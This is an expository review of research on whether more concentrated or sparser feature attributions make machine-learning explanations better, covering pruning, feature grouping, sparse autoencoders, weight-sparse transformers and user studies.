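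Adversarial training doesn't always concentrate attribution. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested traffic-sign classifiers. Under integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the Gini index by 0.01 on German signs but lowered it by 0.05 on American ones. The adversary in these tests could make only tiny changes (ε = 0.01), which might explain the lack of a clear gain. But another network, adversarially trained on the American signs with ε = 0.1, also had an index 0.03 lower than its normally trained counterpart.

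### Pruning and the level at which it stops helping

Pruning removes connections from a network, usually those with the smallest weights. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned an ImageNette classifier in stages and retrained it after each one. Its accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, even after they removed 70% of the weights, so the models they compared were almost equally accurate.

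The benefits ended at different levels of pruning:

- **Concentration:** The Gini index peaked at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients. At 50% and above, background noise returned to the images of the attributions.
- **Faithfulness:** The researchers removed the pixels with the highest attributions first and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A rapid fall suggests that those pixels mattered. Plain gradients did best at about 20% pruning, and integrated gradients at 50–70%.
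- **Concepts:** For pictures of parachutes, the researchers extracted the visual patterns that contributed most to the network's decisions. Up to 20% pruning, these were mainly brightly coloured canopies. From 30%, they increasingly included water and unrelated textures, and by 70% most were mixed or irrelevant.

For integrated gradients, the most concentrated explanations were not the most faithful. The findings about concepts come from one class of image and depend on the researchers' own judgement of the patterns.

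In the traffic-sign experiments, pruning a trained network changed the Gini index by at most 0.01, yet Suwal and colleagues found that the explanations looked clearer and did better on the same kind of faithfulness test. They concluded that the index had failed to reflect a real improvement. Pruning before training lowered the index by as much as 0.25, and the network with that drop was also 6.3 points less accurate than the unpruned one.

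A model can score higher on faithfulness because it is more fragile, as Zhang (2026) found with pruned vision transformers in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. When Zhang deleted the top-ranked pixels, the pruned networks lost confidence faster than the original, which would normally count as a sign of better explanations. But they also lost confidence faster when the pixels were deleted in random order. The advantage of the ranked order over the random one was 0.18 in the original network, 0.14 with 70% of the weights removed, and 0.01 with 90% removed, so the pruned networks' explanations were no better. Fragility might also account for the high faithfulness of integrated gradients in the heavily pruned ImageNette classifier, and a test with random removal could settle this.

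Zhang also looked for class circuits, small sets of internal nodes that are enough to reproduce the decision about one class. The circuits took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original network and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned networks. By this measure, removing most of the weights did not make the decisions simpler.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A researcher can attribute a difference in concentration to models A and B only by using the same explainer, baseline, settings, cases and features for both. Image resolution can matter too. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and finds that the difference in their Gini indices depends on the spatial scale of the measurement.

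The training data should also be the same, and there should be enough of it. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared the SHAP values of well-performing models of various types, trained on increasing amounts of data. The explanations varied a great deal with fewer than 128 samples and gradually converged as the number of samples grew. A difference between A and B therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between copies of A trained on different samples of the data.

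How each model was trained can also matter. Networks usually get extra training after pruning, and Zhang found that this training alone changed most measures of neurons, internal features and attributions at least as much as removing 70% of the weights did. A fair test therefore compares the pruned network with an unpruned one given the same extra training.

Models A and B need similar accuracy because a model can concentrate its attribution by ignoring useful information. Their explanations also need to be similarly faithful, and using the same explainer doesn't guarantee this. Carmichael and Scheirer's tests suggest that if A is additive and B has complex interactions, SHAP may describe A well and B badly.

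Repeating the comparison with several explainers helps, provided that they work in different ways. On artificial data for which Ayad and colleagues knew the true importances, three versions of SHAP agreed closely with each other, probably because they share a method, but were further from those values than the other explainers were.

The published comparisons meet some of these conditions:

| Comparison | Same explainer for each model | Largest loss of accuracy | Faithfulness |
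|---|---|---|---|
| Chalasani and colleagues | yes | 4.7% | not reported |
| Bhusal and colleagues | yes | 25.5 points | measured |
| Suwal and colleagues, ImageNette | yes | 1.1 points | measured, differs between models |
| Suwal and colleagues, traffic signs | yes | 6.3 points | measured, differs between models |

None of them makes the explanations equally faithful before comparing their concentration. Zhang did something similar for circuits, trimming each one to the same level of agreement with its network before counting the nodes. Otherwise, a circuit could be smaller merely because it reproduced its network's decisions less accurately.

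A researcher could fix how closely an explanation must reproduce the model's output, then count the features each model needs to reach that level. Effective complexity does this if both models' outputs are on the same scale and the tolerance is the same for both. The count would still depend on how the explainer ranks the features. But squaring the attributions wouldn't change it, and an explainer that always chose age would do badly unless the model depended on age.

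## How much depends on which features are used and what they mean?

A fair comparison gives models A and B the same features, but the scores still depend on which features are chosen. Suppose the rent data include each flat's area and distance twice, once from the landlord's advert and once from the land register, and the two sources always agree. A linear model can then split the weight of 10 per square metre between the two area columns in any proportion without changing any predicted rent.

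How it divides the weight depends on the training method. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so an equal split costs less: 5² + 5² = 50, whereas 10² + 0² = 100. The lasso uses the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, so both options cost the same: 5 + 5 = 10 + 0. In practice, the usual software adjusts one weight at a time and tends to leave everything on one copy. If both penalties are too small to change the total weights noticeably, the flat of 80 m² at 2 km gets these scores:

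| Model | Attributions to area (two copies) | Attributions to distance (two copies) | Effective number | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no duplicates | 200 | 60 | 1.7 | 0.27 |
| Lasso | 200 and 0 | 60 and 0 | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| Ridge | 100 and 100 | 30 and 30 | 3.4 | 0.27 |

All three models predict a rent of 960, but the ridge model has twice the lasso model's effective number and a much lower Gini index. The table uses the version of SHAP that can combine any feature values. The version limited to realistic combinations would give both models the ridge attributions, including credit for two columns that the lasso model ignores.

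Analysts usually delete exact duplicates, but near-duplicates are common. Suppose 50 genes become active together because they belong to the same process in the cell. A lasso model may put nearly all the weight on one of them, while a ridge model spreads it over all 50, and the two may predict almost equally well. The lasso model's short list accurately describes that model, but a biologist would be wrong to conclude from it that the other 49 genes are irrelevant to the disease. A lasso model trained on different patients might well pick a different gene.

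Merging columns has the opposite effect. Replacing the 100 thermometer readings with their mean lowers the effective number from 100 to 1, and a similar change is possible for any model. A lender could store model B's output in a column named "risk index" and then use a new model that copies that column. Every decision would stay the same, but the new model would have an effective number of 1, compared with about 12 for A. B's 300 main features would still determine the outcome through the risk index. An ordinary credit score is a little like this, because a lender's model receives it as one feature although another model calculated it from many.

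Categorical features raise the same problem, because software often splits one into several yes-or-no columns. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) trained a decision tree to predict which customers would leave a phone company. Two of its five features were columns for the type of contract. According to one explanation, a customer would probably stay because the contract was for two years, but the fact that it was not month-to-month counted against staying. A reader would expect both facts to favor staying. The researchers suggest adding the columns back together before writing the explanation, which would make it more accessible but, they think, less faithful to the model.

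### Pixels, regions and shapes

With images, the choice of feature can change the effective number of features a thousandfold. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, or 49 square regions of 32 by 32 pixels. If an explanation highlights one region evenly and nothing else, the effective number is 1 when the features are regions and 1,024 when they are pixels, although the viewer sees the same bright square. The Gini index, which doesn't change when every feature is duplicated the same number of times, is 0.98 in both cases.

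None of these measures considers where the pixels are. A thousand adjacent pixels might show a bird's head, while a thousand scattered ones might look like dust. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a score for this difference, Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness. It takes the 20% of pixels with the largest absolute attributions and measures two things:

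- the area of the smallest convex shape that encloses them all
- the length of their minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of lines that connects every pixel to the rest

The score is then

compactness = (1 ÷ √area) × (number of pixels ÷ length of the tree)

multiplied by the image's diagonal to give convenient numbers. To see how it works, take an image of 10 by 10 pixels in which four pixels share all the attribution equally, and apply the formula to those four. If they form a small square, the area is 1 and the tree has a length of 3, so the score before the last multiplication is 1.33. If they are in the four corners, the area is 81, the length is 27 and the score is 0.016. The entropy complexity is 1.39 and the Gini index 0.96 in both cases.

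Mesgari and colleagues found similar cases among real explanations. Each row of the table compares two of them:

| Existing measure | Scores on that measure | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy complexity | 9.13 and 9.21 | 117 and 106 |
| Gini index | 0.83 and 0.88 | 148 and 122 |
| Effective complexity | 50,172 and 50,176 | 161 and 125 |

In the second row, the explanation with more concentrated attribution is less compact. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because both effective complexity values are nearly the size of the whole image. With both values so close to the maximum, the measure could hardly have distinguished the two explanations.

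Compactness can't replace a measure of concentration, because it keeps the same proportion of pixels from every explanation and so doesn't measure how many of them matter. It also favours blobs, and when Mesgari and colleagues gradually blurred one explanation, its score kept rising well past the version they thought looked best. GradCAM scored highest, partly because it typically rates the cells of a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges the result to fit the image, so it starts with 49 features instead of 50,176. The researchers describe compactness as a measure of legibility, which they regard as a first step towards understanding, and they have not yet tested it on people.

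### Features that the reader understands

A short list of features is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what they mean. If a model's top three features are pixel 20,417, the 83rd coordinate of a word's numerical code, and the ratio of two laboratory values, most readers learn nothing from their names. Formulas based on attribution shares can't measure this problem, because renaming a feature doesn't change its share.

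Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire in which people rate how well they understand what a feature means, how it is measured, and why it might help to predict the outcome. They refined and tested its eight questions for numerical features and nine for categorical features on 1,440 participants. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Both reasons are one word long, but only "income" is clear.

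The scale measures whether people think they understand a feature, which may differ from whether they do. The score also depends on who gives the ratings. Doctors and patients would probably rate a liver enzyme differently, so one model could be easier than another to explain to doctors but harder to explain to patients, even though each model's entropy complexity stays the same.

The researchers then tested whether understandable features make better explanations. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used the phone company's data and a medical dataset for predicting whether someone smokes. For each dataset, they trained one random forest on the five most informative features. They trained another on the five that people found most understandable among the top eight or nine. For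 smoking, the features were:

- **Most informative:** a liver enzyme (GTP), serum creatinine, height, gender and haemoglobin
- **More understandable:** height, age, gender, haemoglobin and weight

Choosing familiar features had almost no effect on balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class), which went from 75.4% to 75.5% for smoking and from 75.4% to 75.3% for the phone company. A forest with all 24 medical features reached 83.1%. Its settings were slightly different, but the gap suggests that using only a few features lowered balanced accuracy by several points.

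Sixty people then saw pairs of written explanations and chose the one they understood better. They chose the explanation from the model with more understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons on the phone data and 200 of 300 on the medical data. After allowing for differences between participants, the researchers estimated the chance of preferring it at 64.5% and 71.6%. Every model had five features, so the number of features can't explain the preference.

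The evidence is still limited. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, and the average differences were only 1.03 and 0.08 points, neither statistically significant. The two medical models also shared three of their five features, which left little room for a difference. Rossberg and colleagues asked participants which explanation they understood better but did not test whether they had understood it. The ratings also suggest that a feature's name can be a poor guide to how easily people understand it. "Hearing (right)" scored surprisingly low, possibly because people didn't know the units.

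### Explaining a model in terms it doesn't use

Choosing understandable inputs is not always possible, because complex models often perform best on raw data such as pixels. An alternative is to keep the model unchanged and calculate attributions for other features that people understand. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) does this with Shapley values. Its method converts the raw input into a few meaningful features, mixes the values of those features from different cases, and converts each mixture back into raw data for the model to process.

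Converting meaningful features back into raw data is often the hard part. A program can count the windows in a photograph of a house, but "eleven windows" isn't enough to recreate the photograph. *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025) presents Latent SHAP, a method that needs only the conversion from raw data to meaningful features. It relies on the statistical relationship between the two, as an earlier version of the paper, *Latent SHAP* (2022), explains. The researchers measured the method's faithfulness on two controlled datasets, including one with images of simple shapes. They also demonstrated it on vision, language and cybersecurity tasks for which no conversion back was available.

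A statistical relationship can mislead when the list of meaningful features is incomplete. Suppose a model recognises cows by the grass around them, and the list includes the type of animal but not the background. Cows and grass usually appear together, so the explanation may attribute the prediction to the animal. That explanation would be short, easy to understand and what the developers hoped to find, but it would be wrong about which feature the model uses.

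Chemists face the same problem with spectra, where one peak can cover dozens of neighbouring variables. *Spectral Model eXplainer* replaces 374 to 1,166 separate variables with 9 to 22 zones chosen by experts. It reduces each zone to one number, the weighted sum that captures the most variation, and then scores statements about that number, such as "the value for the iron zone is above a certain threshold". It converts the threshold back into a spectrum, which a chemist can lay over a measured one.

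Its simplicity score, which was close to SHAP's, depends on the share of importance held by the top 20 items. These items were statements about zones for this method and single variables for SHAP. With the default of up to eight statements per zone, a dataset with nine zones has at most 72 statements, so the top 20 are more than a quarter of them. The top 20 variables are at most about 5% of all the variables, so the similar scores don't show that the two explanations take the same effort to read. A chemist may find 20 statements about named elements far easier to read than 20 energy readings, or may find that many of the statements repeat each other.

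### Who decides what belongs together

A defender of concentration can reply that these objections apply to poorly chosen lists of features, and that the metric works once the features are meaningful. This reply has considerable merit. In the rent example, adding up the attributions of the duplicate columns gives 200 for area and 60 for distance in both the lasso and ridge models, so the difference between their scores disappears. Grouping pixels into objects, category columns into categories and related genes into processes would remove many similar artifacts.

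The metric doesn't determine which columns should count as one feature. Area and number of rooms could be two features or one feature named "size". If a rule groups correlated columns, someone still has to choose how correlated they must be. The right grouping also depends on the reader. "Credit history" may be enough for a bank's annual report, but a refused applicant needs to know whether the problem was missed payments or too few years of borrowing.

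Expert judgement also affects other scores. For two of the three model types, *Spectral Model eXplainer* agreed with chemists' expectations more often than SHAP did. Its developers point out that this partly reflects the quality of the experts' zones, since the method cannot choose a variable outside them. It would therefore miss any important part of the spectrum that the experts had overlooked.

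Someone who compares A and B on grouped features should therefore fix the groups before seeing either model's attributions, and use the same groups for both. Repeating the comparison with other reasonable groupings would also help. If A needs fewer features under all of them, the choice of grouping hardly matters. If the order changes, the ranking depends partly on how the analyst chose the groups.

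### Few attended positions, many inputs

A neural network also builds its own features, and researchers have tried to make those sparse instead. One early attempt focused on attention, the step in which a language model gives each position in a text a weight and combines the information stored there. Ordinary attention gives every position some weight, while sparse attention can give many positions a weight of exactly zero. Several researchers hoped that the remaining positions would show which words had determined the output.

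*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sparse attention identifies a short list of influential words, using two kinds of network that classified film reviews and newsgroup posts. Attention acts on internal representations, and by that stage each position holds information from many words. The researchers measured how widely the influence on each position was spread, using an entropy that runs from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have the same influence). It averaged between 0.48 and 0.93 with ordinary attention and between 0.46 and 0.91 with sparse attention, so a short list of positions did not correspond to a short list of words. On one set of film reviews, sparser attention also agreed less with the importance of the words.

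Meister and colleagues are less convincing when they state that word importance became more spread out as attention became sparser. They cite negative correlations between their sparsity setting and the entropy of word importance, but a higher setting means sparser attention, so a negative correlation would mean that importance became more concentrated. Their broader finding, that the entropy of word importance was high throughout, doesn't depend on this point. They also mention a contrary result from 2020, when Treviso and Martins found that sparse attention did help with a different method of explaining decisions.

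### Letting training choose the features

Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to look for meaning in those internal representations. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of many thousands of patterns and describes each internal state of the network as a sum of a few of them. For the word "Canada", the active patterns might ideally stand for "country", "North America" and "starts with C". Nobody has to list these concepts in advance, but the developer still chooses how many patterns may be active at once on average. This number is known as L0, and a lower L0 gives a shorter description.

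A description that uses fewer features can be worse. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial data from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 (the average number of active features per input) of 11, the autoencoder learned the concepts correctly. With an L0 of 5, it learned patterns that mixed several concepts, because mixtures reconstruct the data better when too few patterns can be active at once. The mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true concepts under the same limit. They also prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

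In a language model, such a mixture might combine "French poetry" with a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together. The list is short because each item stands for several things, as the "risk index" did. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but in the artificial data it left many of the patterns correct, while setting it too low damaged all of them.

There is no list of true concepts for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how well a small number of patterns could identify labelled properties of a text. On two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the patterns did this best when L0 was around 200. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, even for large models. The best value probably differs between models and layers, and success on this test is only indirect evidence that the patterns are correct, but the results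 contradict the assumption that a sparser description is always easier to interpret.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found only a weak link between how interpretable a sparse autoencoder's patterns are and how useful they are. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, they trained 90 autoencoders with L0 between about 50 and 820. They scored interpretability by asking a language model to describe each pattern and then predict which texts would activate it. They scored usefulness by strengthening one pattern (steering) and checking whether the output reflected the concept while remaining fluent and on task. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.30, so only about 65% of pairs of autoencoders ranked in the same order on both.

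| Approximate L0 | Correlation between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

The correlation was highest for the sparsest autoencoders, which is some support for sparsity. But each row covers only 15 autoencoders, and only the first correlation is statistically significant. The table also doesn't show that the sparsest autoencoders steered best. When Wang and colleagues kept only the patterns with the largest effect on the model's next word, the overall correlation disappeared. That isn't very surprising, because the interpretability score concerns what activates a pattern, while steering depends on what the pattern causes.

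Sparsity doesn't determine which internal features to use. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders, which learn patterns of activity across neurons, partly because single neurons often respond to many unrelated things. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a network's own neurons describe its calculations as sparsely as the learned patterns do, so the choice between them has to rest on something else, such as which a reader can understand.

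### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network that has few connections from the start, instead of describing an ordinary network sparsely. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then exchange information with only a few others, which makes it harder for the network to scatter a concept across many places. Meister and colleagues suspected that networks with sparse attention scatter concepts in this way.

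Gao and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary models that predicted code about equally well. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task, and found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. In contrast, the circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformers were no smaller than those in the original models. But Gao and colleagues removed far more of the weights, did so throughout training, and used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which of these differences led to the smaller circuits.

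Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits to see whether they could understand them. One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, decides whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. Another works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a longer list would dilute this average and cause errors. The model did fail on longer lists, and correctly predicting a failure is better evidence of understanding than a count of connections.

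However, making a model of a given size sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models, because sparse models are so inefficient to train and run. The researchers had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity.

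Later work supports part of the claim and questions another part. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the small circuits do not match the full model's calculations. If so, someone could understand a circuit perfectly and still be mistaken about the model.

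A similar problem affects cross-layer transcoders, which researchers train as sparse substitutes for parts of a network so they can trace its circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small logical model whose steps are known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same results. Similarly, a language model that first identifies a city's country and then the country's currency might appear to go straight from city to currency. Someone who relied on that simpler account would wrongly expect the answer to stay the same if the model got the country wrong.

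## Do people understand or prefer explanations with fewer features?

People predict a small linear model's output better when it uses two features than when it uses eight. This is the clearest experimental support for short explanations, but the people who predicted better did not make better decisions, and in other studies people often preferred the longer of two explanations. Most of these studies varied how many features, words or concepts people saw, not how unevenly a model spread its attribution, so they are only indirect evidence about concentration.

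### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants estimated the sale prices of flats with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. The model used either all eight facts or only the floor area and number of bathrooms, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well.

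The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those with a model first saw its predictions and the real prices for ten New York flats. For each of twelve more flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, with an average error $129,000 higher on flats that cost $1.2 million on average. They did worse even than the groups that saw no weights and could only generalise from the ten examples. The researchers noticed this after the fact, but they found the same pattern in their second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices divided by ten.

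This result is more relevant to concentration because of how the researchers built the two models. They gave both the same constant and the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, so the two-feature model is the eight-feature model with six terms deleted. They also mostly chose flats for which both predictions rounded to the same $100,000. For those flats, deleting the six terms hardly changed the output and made it easier to predict, which is what someone who names only model A's five main features hopes for. But a reader who applies those five features to an arbitrary case can't be sure that leaving out the others will make so little difference.

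Being able to predict the model didn't change how people used it. On ordinary flats, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although in the first experiment they were more confident in it. Their own estimates were also about as accurate. The largest gap between any two groups was about $16,000, roughly 1% of the average price, and people would have made smaller errors on average by copying the model.

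### Noticing when the model is wrong

One flat tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, it predicted $1.5 million, which was almost certainly far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the weights showed the amount added per bathroom. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

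Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the disadvantage of visible weights. People who had just accurately predicted the model's inflated output may have stuck to that number, or the numbers on the screen may have distracted participants from the odd layout of the flat. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared.

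The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, removed the step of guessing the model's output. Seeing the weights again made people correct the model's price less, so the guesses in the earlier experiments can't fully explain the effect. Half of the participants saw a message pointing out that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price about equally well whether or not they saw the weights, which fits the idea that the numbers had distracted people.

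In the earlier experiments, the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes, so there is no reason from this evidence to expect a shorter list to help with oversight. But the participants were laypeople working with linear models of house prices, and a doctor using an unfamiliar kind of model might behave differently.

### How much of a review people need to see

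Words in a text depend on each other more than the features of a flat do. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a model that classifies a film review using only a chosen share of its words. For 100 reviews, they set the share at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. Each of 110 workers saw only the selected words and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, other workers saw the same share of words picked at random.

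When people saw only the selected 10% of words, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% when they saw a random 10%. The researchers report a statistically significant difference at this length, but their test compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right, so it is safer to conclude that the shortest selections were no better than random ones.

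The table gives people's F1 scores for longer selections. F1 combines the share of reviews of a given type that people recognised with how often they were right when they named that type. A perfect score is 1.

| Words shown | Negative reviews, model's words | Negative reviews, random words | Positive reviews, model's words | Positive reviews, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
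| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the benefit of extra words starts to level off around 40%. This fits the results for negative reviews, but people were still improving on positive reviews at 50%. Earlier studies of the same reviews mostly used selections of 10% to 30%.

In one of the paper's examples, a short selection fails because the model picks out "life-affirming", which sounds like praise, but leaves out the "not" before it. The reviewer's opinion depends on both words together. A short list of attributions also hides this kind of interaction.

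The experiment tested how well people understood the reviews more than how well they understood the model. It used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so anyone who worked out the reviewer's opinion also got the model's output right, without knowing anything about the model. Even the shortest selections could contain many words, since 10% of a 500-word review is 50 words. The result is therefore a poor guide to lists of five or ten features, but it is evidence against the assumption that explanations with fewer features are always clearer.

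### When a computer does the arithmetic

Eight weights are difficult partly because of the arithmetic. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a person needs to run a model on one input, and tested 1,000 people on decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks. People were less accurate when a model took more operations. This count does not measure how concentrated the attribution is. If models A and B were both linear with 1,000 non-zero weights, each would take 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, however unevenly the attribution was spread.

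The kind of complexity also matters. *An evaluation of the human interpretability of explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested people on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Participants predicted an output, checked a suggested one, or said whether a change to the input would make the suggestion right or wrong. Introducing newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeating variables did, a difference that a count of features would not capture.

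People may lose little accuracy with a longer list of features when software does the arithmetic. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied explanations that score a type of scene by adding up weights for the objects in a picture. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. They divided 125 people from Mechanical Turk into groups that saw 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images instead. People in the concept groups ticked the concepts they could see in each picture, and the interface calculated the scores of four possible scenes.

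| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s |
| Concepts in the picture that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Model's output predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% |

The last row shows how often the scene that scored highest, based on people's ticks, was the model's actual output. Someone who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100%, because the researchers used only pictures for which the explanation worked. Guessing among four scenes would give 25%.

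People took more than twice as long with 32 concepts as with eight and missed more of the objects, but the concepts they ticked predicted the model's output almost as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. Their recognition and preference data support this advice, but the prediction scores don't. People who saw example images instead of concepts got 60.0% right and took 11.6 seconds per picture, so even the shortest list of concepts offered little advantage over examples.

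### Different tasks favour different explanations

Predicting an output is only one use for an explanation. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, compared three uses and four kinds of attribution list:

- **Faithful** lists followed the model as closely as possible.
- **Sparse** lists set some attributions to zero.
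- **Robust** lists changed little between similar cases.
- **Sparse and robust** lists did both.

Within these constraints, the researchers made every list as faithful as they could. They first tried the lists on small decision trees that simulated users, then tested the resulting predictions on people. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving about ten for each combination of task and list. The participants diagnosed imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on medical knowledge. They studied ten examples and then answered 30 questions.

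| Task | Best for simulated users | Result for all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor use a forbidden measurement? | faithful | faithful beat every other kind |
| Will the risk score rise or fall if one measurement changes? | robust | robust clearly beat only sparse |
| Is the alien healthy or sick? | faithful and sparse, about equal | faithful beat sparse and robust |
| Is the alien healthy or sick? (against the clock) | sparse | no significant differences |

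The best evidence comes from a task involving measurements the model was forbidden to use, and sparse lists did badly in it. The model often relied on the forbidden measurement only slightly, with an attribution of about 0.05, so a sparse list could omit it and hide the violation. Someone checking whether a lender's model uses sex or ethnicity has the same problem with a list of the top five features.

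The evidence for sparse lists under time pressure is much weaker, because it comes from the better-performing half of each group. Nofshin and colleagues report that these people did better with sparse lists than with faithful ones, and no better with faithful lists than with the two robust kinds. Across all participants, none of the differences is significant. The task also favoured sparse lists, because the model depended on so few features at a time that a list could leave out the rest and still be faithful.

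Of the 17 differences that the simulated users had predicted, seven held when all participants were counted, and 13 held when only the better-performing half of each group was counted. The second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose that half by scores on the same questions, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. Scores tended to cluster near perfect or near guessing, so whether someone worked out how to use the list may have mattered more than its length.

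The result for robust lists is also harder to interpret, because several participants who did well with them wrote that they had ignored the lists and worked out the pattern from the examples. The researchers suggest that a list that hardly changes from case to case is easy to ignore, which leaves people more attention for the measurements.

### Short explanations that don't help

Two equally concentrated explanations can differ greatly in how much they help. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines with a coloured band over the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used. The AI looked for a peak or a valley in one short stretch of the line. The researchers shifted the band without changing its size or appearance, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people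 predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines.

| Band over the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned almost nothing from the two least accurate bands. A concentration score would be about the same in all four groups, because the band was equally narrow in each. The comparison between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether small errors matter.

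Many people struggled even with a short, fully correct explanation. Of the 51 people who saw it, 23 got at least 80% of the answers right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. People also misjudged their own understanding. In the group with the least accurate bands, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were close to chance.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), 796 participants used explanations to choose between models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. Each participant saw ten pairs of models and picked the model in each pair that they expected to be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test listings were from New York, so the New York model was always the right answer.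 The explanations showed between one and 19 of the top features.

The number of features had no detectable effect. The explanations in this task hardly helped people choose correctly, however many features they showed, so this result need not contradict the flats experiment. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for each source of feature scores, including random numbers as a placebo.

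| Source of the scores | 19 numeric features | Eight extra features, mostly yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

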